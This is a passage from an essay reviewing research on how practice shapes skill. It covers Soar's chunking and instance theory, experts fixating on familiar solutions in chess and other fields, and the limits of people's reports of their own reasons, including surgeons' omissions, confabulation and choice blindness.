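Soar, an AI system based on the work of Allen Newell and his colleagues, learns by *chunking*. When it can't determine what to do next, it creates a subgoal to resolve the question. When it succeeds, it stores a rule that gives the result directly. *Learning Rules and Productions* (Taatgen, 2002) describes a problem with toy blocks in which block C has to end up on block A. Soar can't determine whether to move A onto C or C onto A, so it simulates both moves. It then learns to prefer moving one block onto another whenever both are clear, the first is on the table, and the goal is to have the first on top of the second.

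Soar finds the conditions for a new rule by tracing the result back through its reasoning to the features of the original situation that the result depended on. In principle, the conditions then include every relevant feature. Soar's manual, *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, defines a learned rule as correct if it always produces the result that the original reasoning would have produced. A rule is *over-general* if it can apply in situations where that reasoning would never have taken place.

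The manual lists several ways this happens. One involves preferences, Soar's term for its reasons for trying one option before another. By default, these do not become conditions of the learned rule. If Soar tried an option only because everything else had failed, and that option produced a result, the new rule will not include the earlier failures as a condition. It can then produce the same result immediately in a situation where a better option would have worked.

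The rules Soar learns can also omit a condition that something be absent. Soar may proceed because it has found no problem, but it often cannot work out which features of the original situation explain why there was none. In the lever example, likewise, the operator goes ahead when the safety rule does not fire.

Facts that Soar recalls while working on a subgoal also cause trouble, because the learned rule does not normally test whether they still hold, and they may change later. This is partly intentional in a system that learns from instructions, since a rule that worked only with the instructions at hand would save no effort. The manual advises having the reasoning also check for features of the present situation that correspond to the instructions. Those checks do become conditions of the rule, which can then work without the instructions. For a call to Mary, the reasoning might read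 the number currently in your address book.

In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) explain why Soar would have difficulty removing such errors itself. Chunking adds rules but never deletes or changes them, and Soar cannot inspect its own rules. Learned rules can also slow the program down if they are hard to match. On a magic-square puzzle, chunking cut the number of actions by a factor of more than six, yet the program took four times as long because it spent so much time testing whether the new rules applied. Tambe and colleagues found this slowdown in only four of several dozen tasks, so compilation usually saves time.

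### Remembering answers instead of building rules

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) explains automatic performance without compiled rules. Beginners use an algorithm, a general method that gets the right answer slowly. A child adding 3 and 4 counts up, and each time also stores a separate memory of the problem and its answer. Later, recall and counting run at the same time, and the child gives whichever answer arrives first. As memories accumulate, one of them is more likely to come back quickly, until the child no longer needs to count. The algorithm remains available, so adults can still add by counting.

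The theory accounts for the usual shape of improvement with practice, which is large at first and then smaller and smaller. If N is the number of practice trials, the time for a trial is approximately

RT = a + b · N⁻ᶜ,

where a is the fastest time a person could ever reach, b is how much slower they were at the start, and c is how quickly they learn. ACT predicts a similar curve, so the curve alone cannot decide between the theories. They differ more clearly about what happens when the task changes.

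| | What practice adds | New items of the same kind | Familiar item, but the right answer has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge compilation (ACT) | Shorter rules, some of them general | Fast, but may miss a simpler method | Old answer, unless the rule still tests what changed |
| Production compilation (ACT-R) | More specific rules for frequent cases | Fast if the rule matches, otherwise back to general rules | Old answer, until failures count against the rule |
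| Chunking (Soar) | Rules with conditions traced from the reasoning | Fast wherever the conditions hold | New reasoning if the change affects a condition, otherwise the old answer |
| Instance theory | Memories of particular answers | Slow, because the person has to use the algorithm | Old answer, if memory is faster than the algorithm |

Neither kind of theory can fully explain how people perform on new items. Logan points to many experiments in which people got better at judging the items they had practiced but not at judging others. Yet the LISP students got faster at frequent pairs of functions even though the data were new each time, so they could not simply have remembered the answers. What carries over probably depends on whether the items repeat during practice or only the pattern does.

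Each problem in the water-jar task has new numbers but the same pattern, so people must be carrying over the method, not the last answer. Anderson's composite rules could do this, but they need several successes to become strong, whereas Crooks and McNeil found that a single set problem was enough to make most students miss the short method. The two general rules behind the DC-10 example need only one past success to recall. People may begin by recalling and copying what worked last time, and later use a compiled rule that involves no recall. This would explain why one problem was enough to produce the set and why forty made it so much harder to escape. Taatgen and Lee did not apply their model to the water jars, so this remains a conjecture.

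## Do experts get stuck on familiar solutions, and do they notice?

If practice only narrowed what people try, chess masters should be the most rigid players. Chess is a good test of this because tournament players have numerical ratings based on their results. The ratings have a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the ratings are) of 200, so a Candidate Master, at about 2100, is three standard deviations above the mean.

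### A long mate that hides a short one

Bilalić and colleagues showed strong players a position in which White can force checkmate in two ways, and asked them for the shortest. The familiar way is the *smothered mate*, which takes five moves and which young players learn early. White gives several checks with a knight and then sacrifices the queen next to the black king. A black rook has to capture the queen, which blocks the king's last escape square, and the knight gives mate. The other way takes three moves, but players know it less well because it comes up less often. After the same first check, White moves the queen to a square from which it threatens mate in two places at once.

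In a twin position, one black bishop stands on a different square and guards the square where the knight would give mate, so the smothered mate no longer works but the three-move mate still does. The original position corresponds to the critical problems of the water-jar task, and the twin corresponds to the extinction problems. The players needed no set problems because they had learned the familiar method years before.

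The players thought aloud and had no time limit. Those who missed the short mate in the first position then tried the twin position. Three groups of weaker players tried only the twin.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate, familiar mate available | Found the short mate, familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| 6 International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
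| 11 Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| 11 Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 Class A players | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| 8 Class B players | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| 8 Class C players | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Every expert who missed the short mate in the first position found it in the twin, so they all knew enough to find it.

Bilalić and colleagues measured the size of the effect by finding weaker players who did about as badly on the twin, which had no familiar mate to distract them, as the experts had done on the first position. The International Masters' 50 percent on the first position was closest to the Class A players' 63 percent on the twin. The Masters' 18 percent was close to Class B's 13 percent, and the Candidate Masters scored zero, like Class C. In each pair the gap in skill is about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. A player rated that far below an opponent has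 almost no chance of winning an ordinary game.

The groups are small, and the last match is weak evidence because nobody can score below zero. A second experiment, which used positions from more ordinary play and asked for the best move, avoids that problem. On four of the positions, with a familiar alternative on the board, average scores were 92 percent for International Masters and Grand Masters together, 69 percent for Masters and 35 percent for Candidate Masters. Without the alternative, Class A, B and C players scored 91, 66 and 47 percent. These results fit the estimate of three standard deviations fairly well, though it may be too low for Candidate Masters. The estimate describes how much harder a familiar solution made these particular positions, and doesn't mean that the players temporarily lost 600 points of general ability.

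### Does more skill mean less rigidity?

The position was based on an idea by Pertti Saariluoma, who tested 12 chess players in a 1990 study. After they had solved four problems with the smothered mate, 10 of them missed two shorter mates in a test position. The two who didn't miss them were a master and the group's only grandmaster. Half of the players then practiced one of the shorter mates, and half practiced the other. When they saw the test position again, they found the mate they had just practiced and overlooked the other one.

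Stronger players also did better in the larger study, where each extra 100 rating points multiplied a player's odds of finding the short mate by about 3.7. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that ordinary experts can be rigid, but that rigidity falls as expertise rises and that the way to avoid it is to gain more expertise.

Lack of effort does not explain the difference. All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed searched for a median of 8 or 9 seconds, about as long as those who succeeded (7 to 10 seconds).

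But these times also suggest that the players may have stopped too soon. On the twin position, which lacked the familiar mate, International Masters took 23 seconds on average to find the short mate, and Candidate Masters took 120. A Candidate Master who gave up after 8 seconds had stopped long before success was likely. The smothered mate may have kept players from seeing the shorter one, or made further search seem pointless.

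Ratings are also a flawed way to show that skill reduces rigidity. A chess rating largely measures how well someone finds good moves when acceptable ones are available, so highly rated players should do better here almost by definition. A fairer measure is how much the familiar mate reduced each group's success in finding the short one. With the familiar mate present, the share of players who found the short mate fell from 100 percent to zero among Candidate Masters, to 18 percent among Masters, and to 50 percent among International Masters. Grand Masters apparently showed no drop. Bilalić and colleagues also tried the first position on some players below Candidate Master, who all missed the short mate, but many of them would have missed it anyway. The drop is therefore largest for players who are just good enough to find the short mate when nothing distracts them. Above that level, the results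 still support the claim that rigidity falls with skill. However, they compare different people, and players who were flexible to begin with may be the ones who become Grand Masters.

In the second experiment, the strongest players saw the best move immediately in half of the cases on average, compared with a quarter for Masters and 9 percent for Candidate Masters. This is hard to explain if practice only strengthens the most frequently used response. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that top players remember very many patterns in fine detail, so a small feature of the position can call up a rare move ahead of a common one. ACT's preference for the more specific rule would have a similar effect. Stronger players were also better at recovering from a familiar first idea. On the three positions where anyone saw the best move at once, International Masters and Grand Masters who had not done so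 still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

A third experiment tested whether knowing an exception to a familiar method can also mislead experts. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one line of play, including five Grand Masters. In the first position, the standard plan of advancing a certain pawn is right. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and the plan is bad, as specialists in this line know. Everyone solved both. In the third, the bishop stays on that square, but a knight has also moved, which makes the plan good again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players mentioned the plan and rejected it. They knew when the plan usually fails, but did not notice that the reason no longer applied.

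### Where the players looked

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked the eye movements of a new set of Candidate Masters to find out why players missed the short mate. One group got the position with both mates and the other got the twin. No one in the first group found the short mate, and everyone in the second did.

The analysis uses squares that matter for only one of the two mates, three for the smothered mate and four for the short one. To track how players' gaze changed over time, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, analyzed the first ten seconds and the last five separately and divided the time in between into four equal parts. Players with both mates available kept looking at the smothered-mate squares throughout and spent little time on the short-mate squares, although they said they were looking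 for a shorter solution. Players with the twin position looked about equally at both sets at first, then began to concentrate on the short-mate squares shortly before announcing the answer.

*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) reports that the group with both mates had only five players. When the experimenters told them afterwards that the quick mate had been possible in the first position too, the players were shocked. One insisted that it must be a different problem, saying, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

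Seeing the first position also slowed players on its twin. Players who had already tried the position with both mates took 78 seconds to find the short mate in the twin, while comparable players who saw only the twin took 37. Bilalić and colleagues think the familiar mate kept distracting players even after it had stopped working. Another explanation is that the players had just decided that a nearly identical position contained no quicker mate, so they had some reason not to look again.

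Bilalić and McLeod report that the players with both mates took an average of 37 seconds to declare the smothered mate the fastest. The earlier review gives the same figure for how long the players who saw only the twin took to succeed. One of these figures may be a mistake, but if both are right, the two groups spent equally long on their positions. Stopping too soon would then be a poor explanation of the first group's failure, and the smothered mate did block the better idea.

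### When the familiar move is bad

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without a rating). The study used four positions that seem to contain a familiar checkmate in one corner. In each, a defending piece makes the mate impossible, and the best move is elsewhere. The familiar move is still good in one position, though not the best. In the other three, it is a blunder that loses material or badly weakens White's position. The players had up to three minutes for each position, and eight unrelated problems disguised the purpose of the study.

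Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the familiar move when it was good. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it when it was a blunder. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder motivates players to look for another idea by showing them that the familiar one does not work, while a good move gives them no such feedback.

Only one position in the comparison had a good familiar move, and it may have differed from the others in other ways too. Every player also saw it before the other three, so practice with the task could have helped them later. Still, the finding fits the first chess experiment, in which experts stayed with the smothered mate when it worked and found the short mate when it didn't.

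Players seem to avoid a familiar move that turns out badly only if they can foresee the outcome. In one position from the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move loses the game by force. Every player noticed that move first, and only 13 percent of Candidate Masters found the best one, their lowest score on any position. Players therefore persist most with a familiar method when it is good enough, or looks good enough to them.

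Some players in Sheridan and Reingold's study were wrong about what the familiar move would achieve. Of the 16 who chose it in the first position, two experts and four novices had not ruled out checkmate. The pattern looked right to them, and they missed the defender that prevented it. The other ten correctly thought that the move improved White's position.

The water-jar results fit this boundary less neatly, because many people fail the extinction problem even though their method visibly gives the wrong amount. No expert in the chess studies failed the twin position in a comparable way. Experts know many ways to attack a king, so when one fails they can try others, whereas people in a water-jar study have often learned only one formula. Having these alternatives may be the main advantage of real expertise over a few minutes of practice.

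Experts outside chess also overlook things once they have a good answer. Radiologists who have found one abnormality on an X-ray often miss a second, even one they would notice if it were there alone. Bilalić and McLeod present this and many other biases as forms of the Einstellung effect. Sheridan and Reingold are more cautious and call the causes of the radiologists' errors controversial.

### Did the players know what they were doing?

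An eye tracker records where people look and for how long, but not which moves they are considering. The conclusion that the smothered mate directed the players' thinking therefore needs further support.

There is good evidence that where chess players look reflects their skill. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment in which players with an average rating of 2238 looked more at the pieces that mattered for the best move than players averaging 1786 did. The difference appeared within the first five fixations, the brief periods when the eye rests on one spot.

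However, strong players can see parts of the board they are not looking at directly. Sheridan and Reingold's experts began each problem looking at the center of the board and reached the corner with the familiar pattern after 0.4 seconds on average. They could hardly have gone there so quickly unless they had already noticed something of the pattern in their peripheral vision. In the smothered-mate position, several key squares of the two mates are next to each other around the black king. A player looking at one of them could probably see the others, so the lack of direct looks is evidence of neglect but not proof.

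Both mates also begin with the same check and differ only from the next move. The players therefore had to choose between them in a position they were imagining, while the eye tracker recorded where they looked on the real board.

People can also look at the same squares for different reasons. The experts in Sheridan and Reingold's study who chose the best move gradually spent less time looking at the corner with the familiar move, but they often glanced back at it. Judging by what they said afterwards, some were working out how their chosen move would affect the pieces there. One planned to bring a knight over to join the attack. Sheridan and Reingold therefore warn that the earlier study's measure, the share of time spent looking at a region, can exaggerate how stuck a player is.

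It is also unclear whether players miss the better solution because of where they look. Bilalić and colleagues argue that the familiar idea draws attention to the squares that support it, which keeps the better idea from coming to mind. But players might keep looking at those squares because they are still thinking about the smothered mate for some other reason. The chess studies only observed where players looked, so they can't separate these explanations. An experimenter could test them by drawing players' eyes to the squares of the short mate and seeing whether more of them find it.

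The eye-tracking evidence gives little reason to doubt that the players were looking for a shorter mate, as they said. A player might sincerely look for one by trying to speed up the smothered mate, which would keep his eyes on the familiar squares. But the players were wrong about how thoroughly they had searched, as shown by the one who said he would have noticed the simple solution. Bilalić and McLeod say that people in this state are "literally blind" to some details, but the eye movements do not show that.

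Unlike the commuter with her detour, these players did check whether their method was the best one, but they seem to have kept that method in mind while checking. A person can therefore check a procedure, find nothing wrong and become more confident in it, even though the check was too narrow to reveal the problem.

Other experts do not expect the effect either. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 players, with an average rating of 2231, both solutions to the smothered-mate position and asked what percentage of players at each level would find the short one. They guessed 86 percent of International Masters, 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 50, 18 and 0 percent. One player said that no Master would miss it. Having just seen the short solution must have made it look easier to find, but coaches and examiners usually know the answer too when they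 judge how hard a problem is.

### Misleading knowledge and changed rules

In the chess studies, the better solution was always one that chess experts could be expected to find. Other researchers have tested what happens when people's expertise misleads them.

In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) gave 24 students puzzles in which they had to find a word that forms a phrase with each of three given words. With "plate," "broken" and "rest," the answer is "home." Someone who knows baseball will think of home plate at once. Wiley also made misleading versions, such as "plate," "broken" and "shot," where "home" fits the first two words but the answer is "glass." The words appeared one at a time, so the students had several seconds to settle on "home" before the last word ruled it out.

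Students who knew a lot about baseball and students who knew little each solved half of the neutral puzzles. On the misleading ones, the knowledgeable students solved 15 percent and the others 40 percent. The knowledgeable students also gave more wrong answers related to baseball, on 31 percent of misleading puzzles compared with 11 percent, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. Their knowledge did not help on puzzles whose answer was a baseball term, where they solved 38 percent and the others 40 percent.

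Each student had only five misleading puzzles, so the difference amounts to about one puzzle per person. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) reported three experiments of this kind and again concluded that knowledge can act as a mental set. *Effects of Working Memory Capacity on a Remote Associates Task* (Ricks, Turley-Ames and Wiley, 2006), a larger study with the same puzzles, gave weaker support. In results from about 115 students, knowing more about baseball again seemed to make the misleading puzzles harder, but the effect was not statistically significant. The effect is probably smaller than the original experiment suggested.

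Another well-known result failed to replicate. Hecht and Proffitt reported in 1995 that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container. They suggested that years of carrying drinks had given them a way of picturing liquids that was wrong for the task. Two years later, a better-controlled study by Vasta and others found that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

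In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg published a more direct test of what happens when a practiced skill no longer fits the task. They had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Changes that affected only what the players saw did more harm to novices, while changes to the deeper structure of the game did more harm to experts. The experts had started with more skill, though, and still played the altered game better than the novices did.

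Sternberg sees such results as evidence that expertise has a drawback, because people can become so used to one approach that they struggle to see another. Bilalić and colleagues reply that changing the rules creates a new game in which the bridge players are not experts. Similarly, knowing about baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles. This objection works against the general claim that experts are inflexible in their own field. It is weaker when the question is whether a procedure survives a change in the facts that made it right, because the rule change is then the point of the test. More expertise helped the chess players because the better move was also part of chess. It gives less protection when the rules change, because the expert's experience comes from the old rules.

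Rules change in many professions. Wiley describes a 1991 study by Marchant and others in which accountants and novices read about a tax rule that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The expert accountants were less likely than the novices to apply the rule correctly, even though they had just read it.

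## Can skilled people say why they act as they do?

The chess players who missed the short mate were sincere but wrong about how thoroughly they had searched. People explaining their own actions can leave out things they do, or give reasons that did not influence them. Psychologists have mostly studied the first error in experts and the second in ordinary people making a single choice, so neither line of research directly shows how practice affects people's ability to explain their actions.

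The philosopher Michael Polanyi is the usual source for the claim that we know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip steers toward the side she is falling to, which brings the bicycle upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at twice the speed she needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Cyclists follow this rule well enough to stay up, but hardly any of them could state it. They never worked it out, so, like the typists, they have not lost anything.

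### What surgeons leave out

Builders of expert systems like MYCIN depended on specialists being able to describe what they knew. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff notes that AI researchers widely regarded getting this knowledge out of people as extremely hard work. But D'Agapeyeff, whose company built such systems, thought it could be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the subject.

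*Cognitive task analysis* is one method for getting experts to explain more of what they do. In a structured interview, an analyst takes the expert through a task and asks about each action, each decision and the conditions for it. Researchers can then compare the results with what experts say unprompted and count what the unprompted accounts omit.

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons with a reputation as outstanding teachers while they taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed the same surgeons to draw up a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as how hard one can push without causing harm. While teaching, the most thorough surgeon had explained how to do half of the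 steps and mentioned 43 percent of the decisions. The other two had explained 30 and 26 percent of the steps and mentioned 25 and 38 percent of the decisions, respectively.

Medical educators often say that experts leave out about 70 percent of their decisions when they explain a procedure. Small studies support that figure for decisions in a few procedures, but it is too high for steps in general. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* gives about 70 percent as the share of critical decisions that medical experts typically fail to describe to novices, and *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* reports that clinical teachers recall only about 30 percent of their automated decisions and strategies. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked nine trauma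 surgeons to describe, without an interviewer's prompts, how to insert an emergency shunt in the main artery of the thigh. The surgeons omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, which opens the airway through the front of the neck. They left out 73 percent of the decisions, of which there were only five, and 51 percent of the 27 actions. For basic surgical skills, Yeung, McMillan and colleagues found that surgeons omitted 27 to 40 percent of the steps on average.

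Experts can evidently still describe much of what they leave out, but they need a reminder. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that experts "have literally lost access" to these things, but their own method makes that hard to believe. The list consisted of what the same three surgeons said in interviews, so at least one of them could put every item into words when asked. In the cricothyrotomy study, prompting raised the share of steps that surgeons described from 44 to 66 percent. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, nine experts who watched video clips of bypass operations described 33 decision points, 43 pitfalls and dozens of other things they think about.

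Even with prompting, surgeons did not mention a third of the cricothyrotomy steps. Some of these omissions may reflect disagreement rather than loss. Yeung and colleagues found that all three of their surgeons named the same step only 30 to 48 percent of the time, and a surgeon who considers a step unnecessary has no reason to describe it. *Creation of a universal language for surgical procedures using the step‐by‐step framework* offers another explanation, that the information has become self-evident to the expert, just as someone giving a friend directions to their house probably won't tell her to open the gate.

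Whatever their cause, these omissions hurt learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to the usual lesson on cricothyrotomy or to one based on interviews with six surgeons. The group given the interview-based lesson averaged 17.75 on a 19-point performance checklist, and the group given the usual lesson averaged 15.14. Their scores on a written test did not differ significantly. The lesson's content may not explain all of the difference in performance, because the interview-based group also had a printed aid during practice and a teacher who had taken part in the interviews.

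These studies count how many steps and decisions experts mention, but they don't test whether the experts know the reasons for them. A surgeon may forget to mention sucking out air while withdrawing the camera but still know why it is done, or may always mention it without knowing why.

### Golfers who forget their putts

To find out whether skill makes people less able to report what they do, the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr compared experienced golfers with novices in 2001. They asked both groups to describe how to putt in general and how they had made the putt they had just taken. The experienced golfers wrote more than the novices about putting in general but less about that particular putt. Beilock and Carr called this *expertise-induced amnesia*. They proposed that novices remember the stroke because they attend to each part of it, while experts putt without that attention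 and so remember little.

If so, experts should have attention to spare. In *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, Beilock and her colleagues had people putt while listening for a target word in a stream of spoken words. Experienced golfers putted as accurately as they did without the words, and later recognized more of the words than novices did. The researchers also gave experienced golfers a strangely weighted putter with an S-shaped shaft. With this putter, the golfers remembered individual putts in detail, but the words disrupted their putting. The odd club could explain the longer descriptions by giving the golfers more to describe, but it less easily explains why the words now disrupted their putting.

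A contrary view is that advanced skill involves more thinking, not less. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson had golfers think aloud to compare the two accounts. Putting repeatedly over the same short stretch of indoor carpet may simply need little thought, but on a real green a good player has to read the slope and may well remember doing it.

The word "amnesia" also overstates the result. In *Amnesia Observed*, Schacter (1983) describes playing two rounds of golf with a patient who had amnesia. The patient often could not find his tee shots or recall his strokes on a hole, but he had extensive general knowledge of the game. Beilock and Carr's golfers showed a much weaker version of this pattern. Their memory of a single performance was incomplete, but they gave better explanations of how to putt than the novices did.

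### Running a sugar factory

Some knowledge seems to bypass words from the start. Psychologists call this *implicit learning*: people get better at a task without being able to say what they have learned. In a well-known series of experiments from 1984, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory. Each month the participant chose how many workers to hire, and tried to bring output to 9,000 tons and hold it there. The computer calculated output as

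P = 2W − P₁ + e,

where P is this month's output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, P₁ is last month's output, and e is a random −1, 0 or 1. The awkward part is the minus sign. If output is 6,000 tons and you hire 900 workers every month, then, random changes aside, output jumps to 12,000, drops back to 6,000 and keeps alternating. You have to hire 700 or 800 workers first and about 900 after that.

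With practice, people became better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Verbal instructions improved people's answers but not their control of the factory, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. Berry and Broadbent took these results as evidence for two separate kinds of knowledge.

In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that such experiments do not establish this, because a test of awareness must ask for the knowledge people used and be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that they are conscious of. The questions about the sugar factory may have done neither. For example, a participant might remember that when output was 6,000 tons, hiring 700 workers brought it close to the target. A few dozen memories like this would allow him to do quite well. He could report any of them, but they would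 not help him predict the result of a combination of workers and output that he had never tried.

A more sensitive test is to have people teach someone else. In 1989, William Stanley and his colleagues asked participants to write instructions for a partner who would run the same kind of simulation. The participants' own performance improved well before their instructions were of much use, so some of what they had learned was hard to put into words at first. After long practice, their instructions did help. Practice made these participants better able to explain what they were doing because they were discovering a method rather than compiling one they already had.

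### Reasons that people make up

People who cannot remember why they did something usually give a reason anyway. Sometimes that reason is a *confabulation*, which means they sincerely believe it but it is not why they acted.

The most striking cases come from people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to his right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, and he gave the false reason for choosing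 the shovel as readily as the true reason for choosing the chicken. Because of his condition, the case is weak evidence of how often people with intact brains do the same.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people regularly give reasons for their behavior without knowing what caused it. In one study, 52 passersby in a shop were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, often with a worried glance.

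Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their actions by working out what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, rather than by looking inward. If so, a stranger who only hears about the situation should give much the same explanation. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five factors: whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how much each factor had affected each judgment. Other women, the observers, saw no file and only estimated how such factors would affect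 their judgments.

Nisbett and Bellows calculated each factor's real effect by comparing files with and without it. For intelligence, the real effects correlated almost perfectly with both the readers' reports (0.94) and the observers' guesses (0.98). For the other judgments, the readers' reports were hardly related to the real effects (−0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility), but they still agreed with the observers' guesses (0.77 to 0.89). It is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence, so a reader can be right about that without any access to her own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's reports show self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than an informed observer's guesses.

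Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues later showed that people sometimes give reasons for choices they did not make. In an experiment published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other face. Participants noticed at once on only 13 percent of these trials, and on at most 26 percent even counting everyone who later said something had been odd. On the other switched trials, they explained why they had chosen the face they had been handed, and some named features, such as earrings, that the woman they had actually chosen did not have. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 percent said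 they would notice if someone switched the photographs, much like the chess player who was sure he would have seen the quick mate.

Choice blindness shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice when it was not their actual reason. It does not show that they also do this on the other twelve trials, where they see the face they chose, although the researchers found little difference between the two sets of explanations. A participant shown the wrong face may also be truthfully describing what he finds attractive about it, having forgotten which of two similar strangers he picked a few seconds earlier.

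### When an explanation can be trusted

The most useful reply to Nisbett and Wilson came from Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who asked what people can report at different moments. Someone working on a problem can say aloud whatever is in their attention at the time. This may slow them down, but it generally doesn't change how they solve the problem, and it gives a reliable though incomplete record. Shortly after a brief task, they can still recall much of what they attended to. If someone later asks them why they acted as they did, they have to fill gaps by inference, and they may produce the kind of theory that Nisbett and Wilson described. Ericsson and Simon, as quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, wanted verbal reports to be "a rich source of data" again, but only reports of what people attended to, made during a task or soon after it.

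Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this. They wrote that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate, and that interrupting people during a process or coaching them to observe it might give different results. They had tested the ordinary situation, in which someone asks for reasons after the event, as when a customer asks the carpenter why he drilled that board.

Asking people to explain a skill can also make them perform it worse. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008), golfers of low and intermediate skill learned a putting task, then either described in detail what they had been doing or did an unrelated verbal task. Among the intermediate golfers, those who had described their putting took longer to return to their earlier standard than those who had done the unrelated task. Giving a description did not slow the low-skill golfers in this way.

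Other critics thought that the participants had been asked an unfair question. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that a woman who read only the file with the spilled coffee could not know how she would have judged the applicant without it. The experimenters could see the effect because they compared groups, which the participants could not do. Smith and Miller also objected that each correlation in the Nisbett and Bellows study compares average reports with average effects for only five factors, and averages can hide individuals who knew very well what had influenced them. They reanalyzed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

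In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks made a similar objection to the stocking study. Suppose shoppers go from left to right and switch to each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before. Position then affects which pair they choose, but they do not weigh it. A shopper who talks about the knit may be truthfully reporting what she compared, even though the pairs were identical. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that the habit of shopping around might explain the result. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more general point that introspection might reveal a process of deciding without revealing what started that process.

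This defense does more to show that the shopper was honest than that her explanation was correct. The knit still doesn't explain why she took home the pair on the right.

Better questioning seems to help. Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with the switched photographs in 2013, but on some trials an interviewer first helped participants retrace their choice step by step, without suggesting any reasons. Participants detected the switch in 80 percent of cases with the interview, compared with about a third without it. The interview may have strengthened their memory of the face as much as their knowledge of why they liked it. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that the information was never available to them, and prompting helped the surgeons in a similar way.

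*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people can know their own reasons. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size and kitchen quality, then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the real weights from each person's own choices, which avoids the problem with group averages. In two such studies, the average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86. In a third study, in which people chose between real films and had to watch a trailer for one they had picked, it was 0.57. Decision scientists who heard about the first task had predicted 0.44 on average.

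Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights correctly. The people who made the choices still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They were worse at saying how they had combined the features. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, so most were wrong, though they did well above the one in six expected by chance.

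These results contradict the stocking study less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, then asked about features that had been printed in front of them for them to weigh. Ericsson and Simon would expect accurate reports under those conditions. People are much worse at reporting influences they never thought of as reasons.

### What practice takes away

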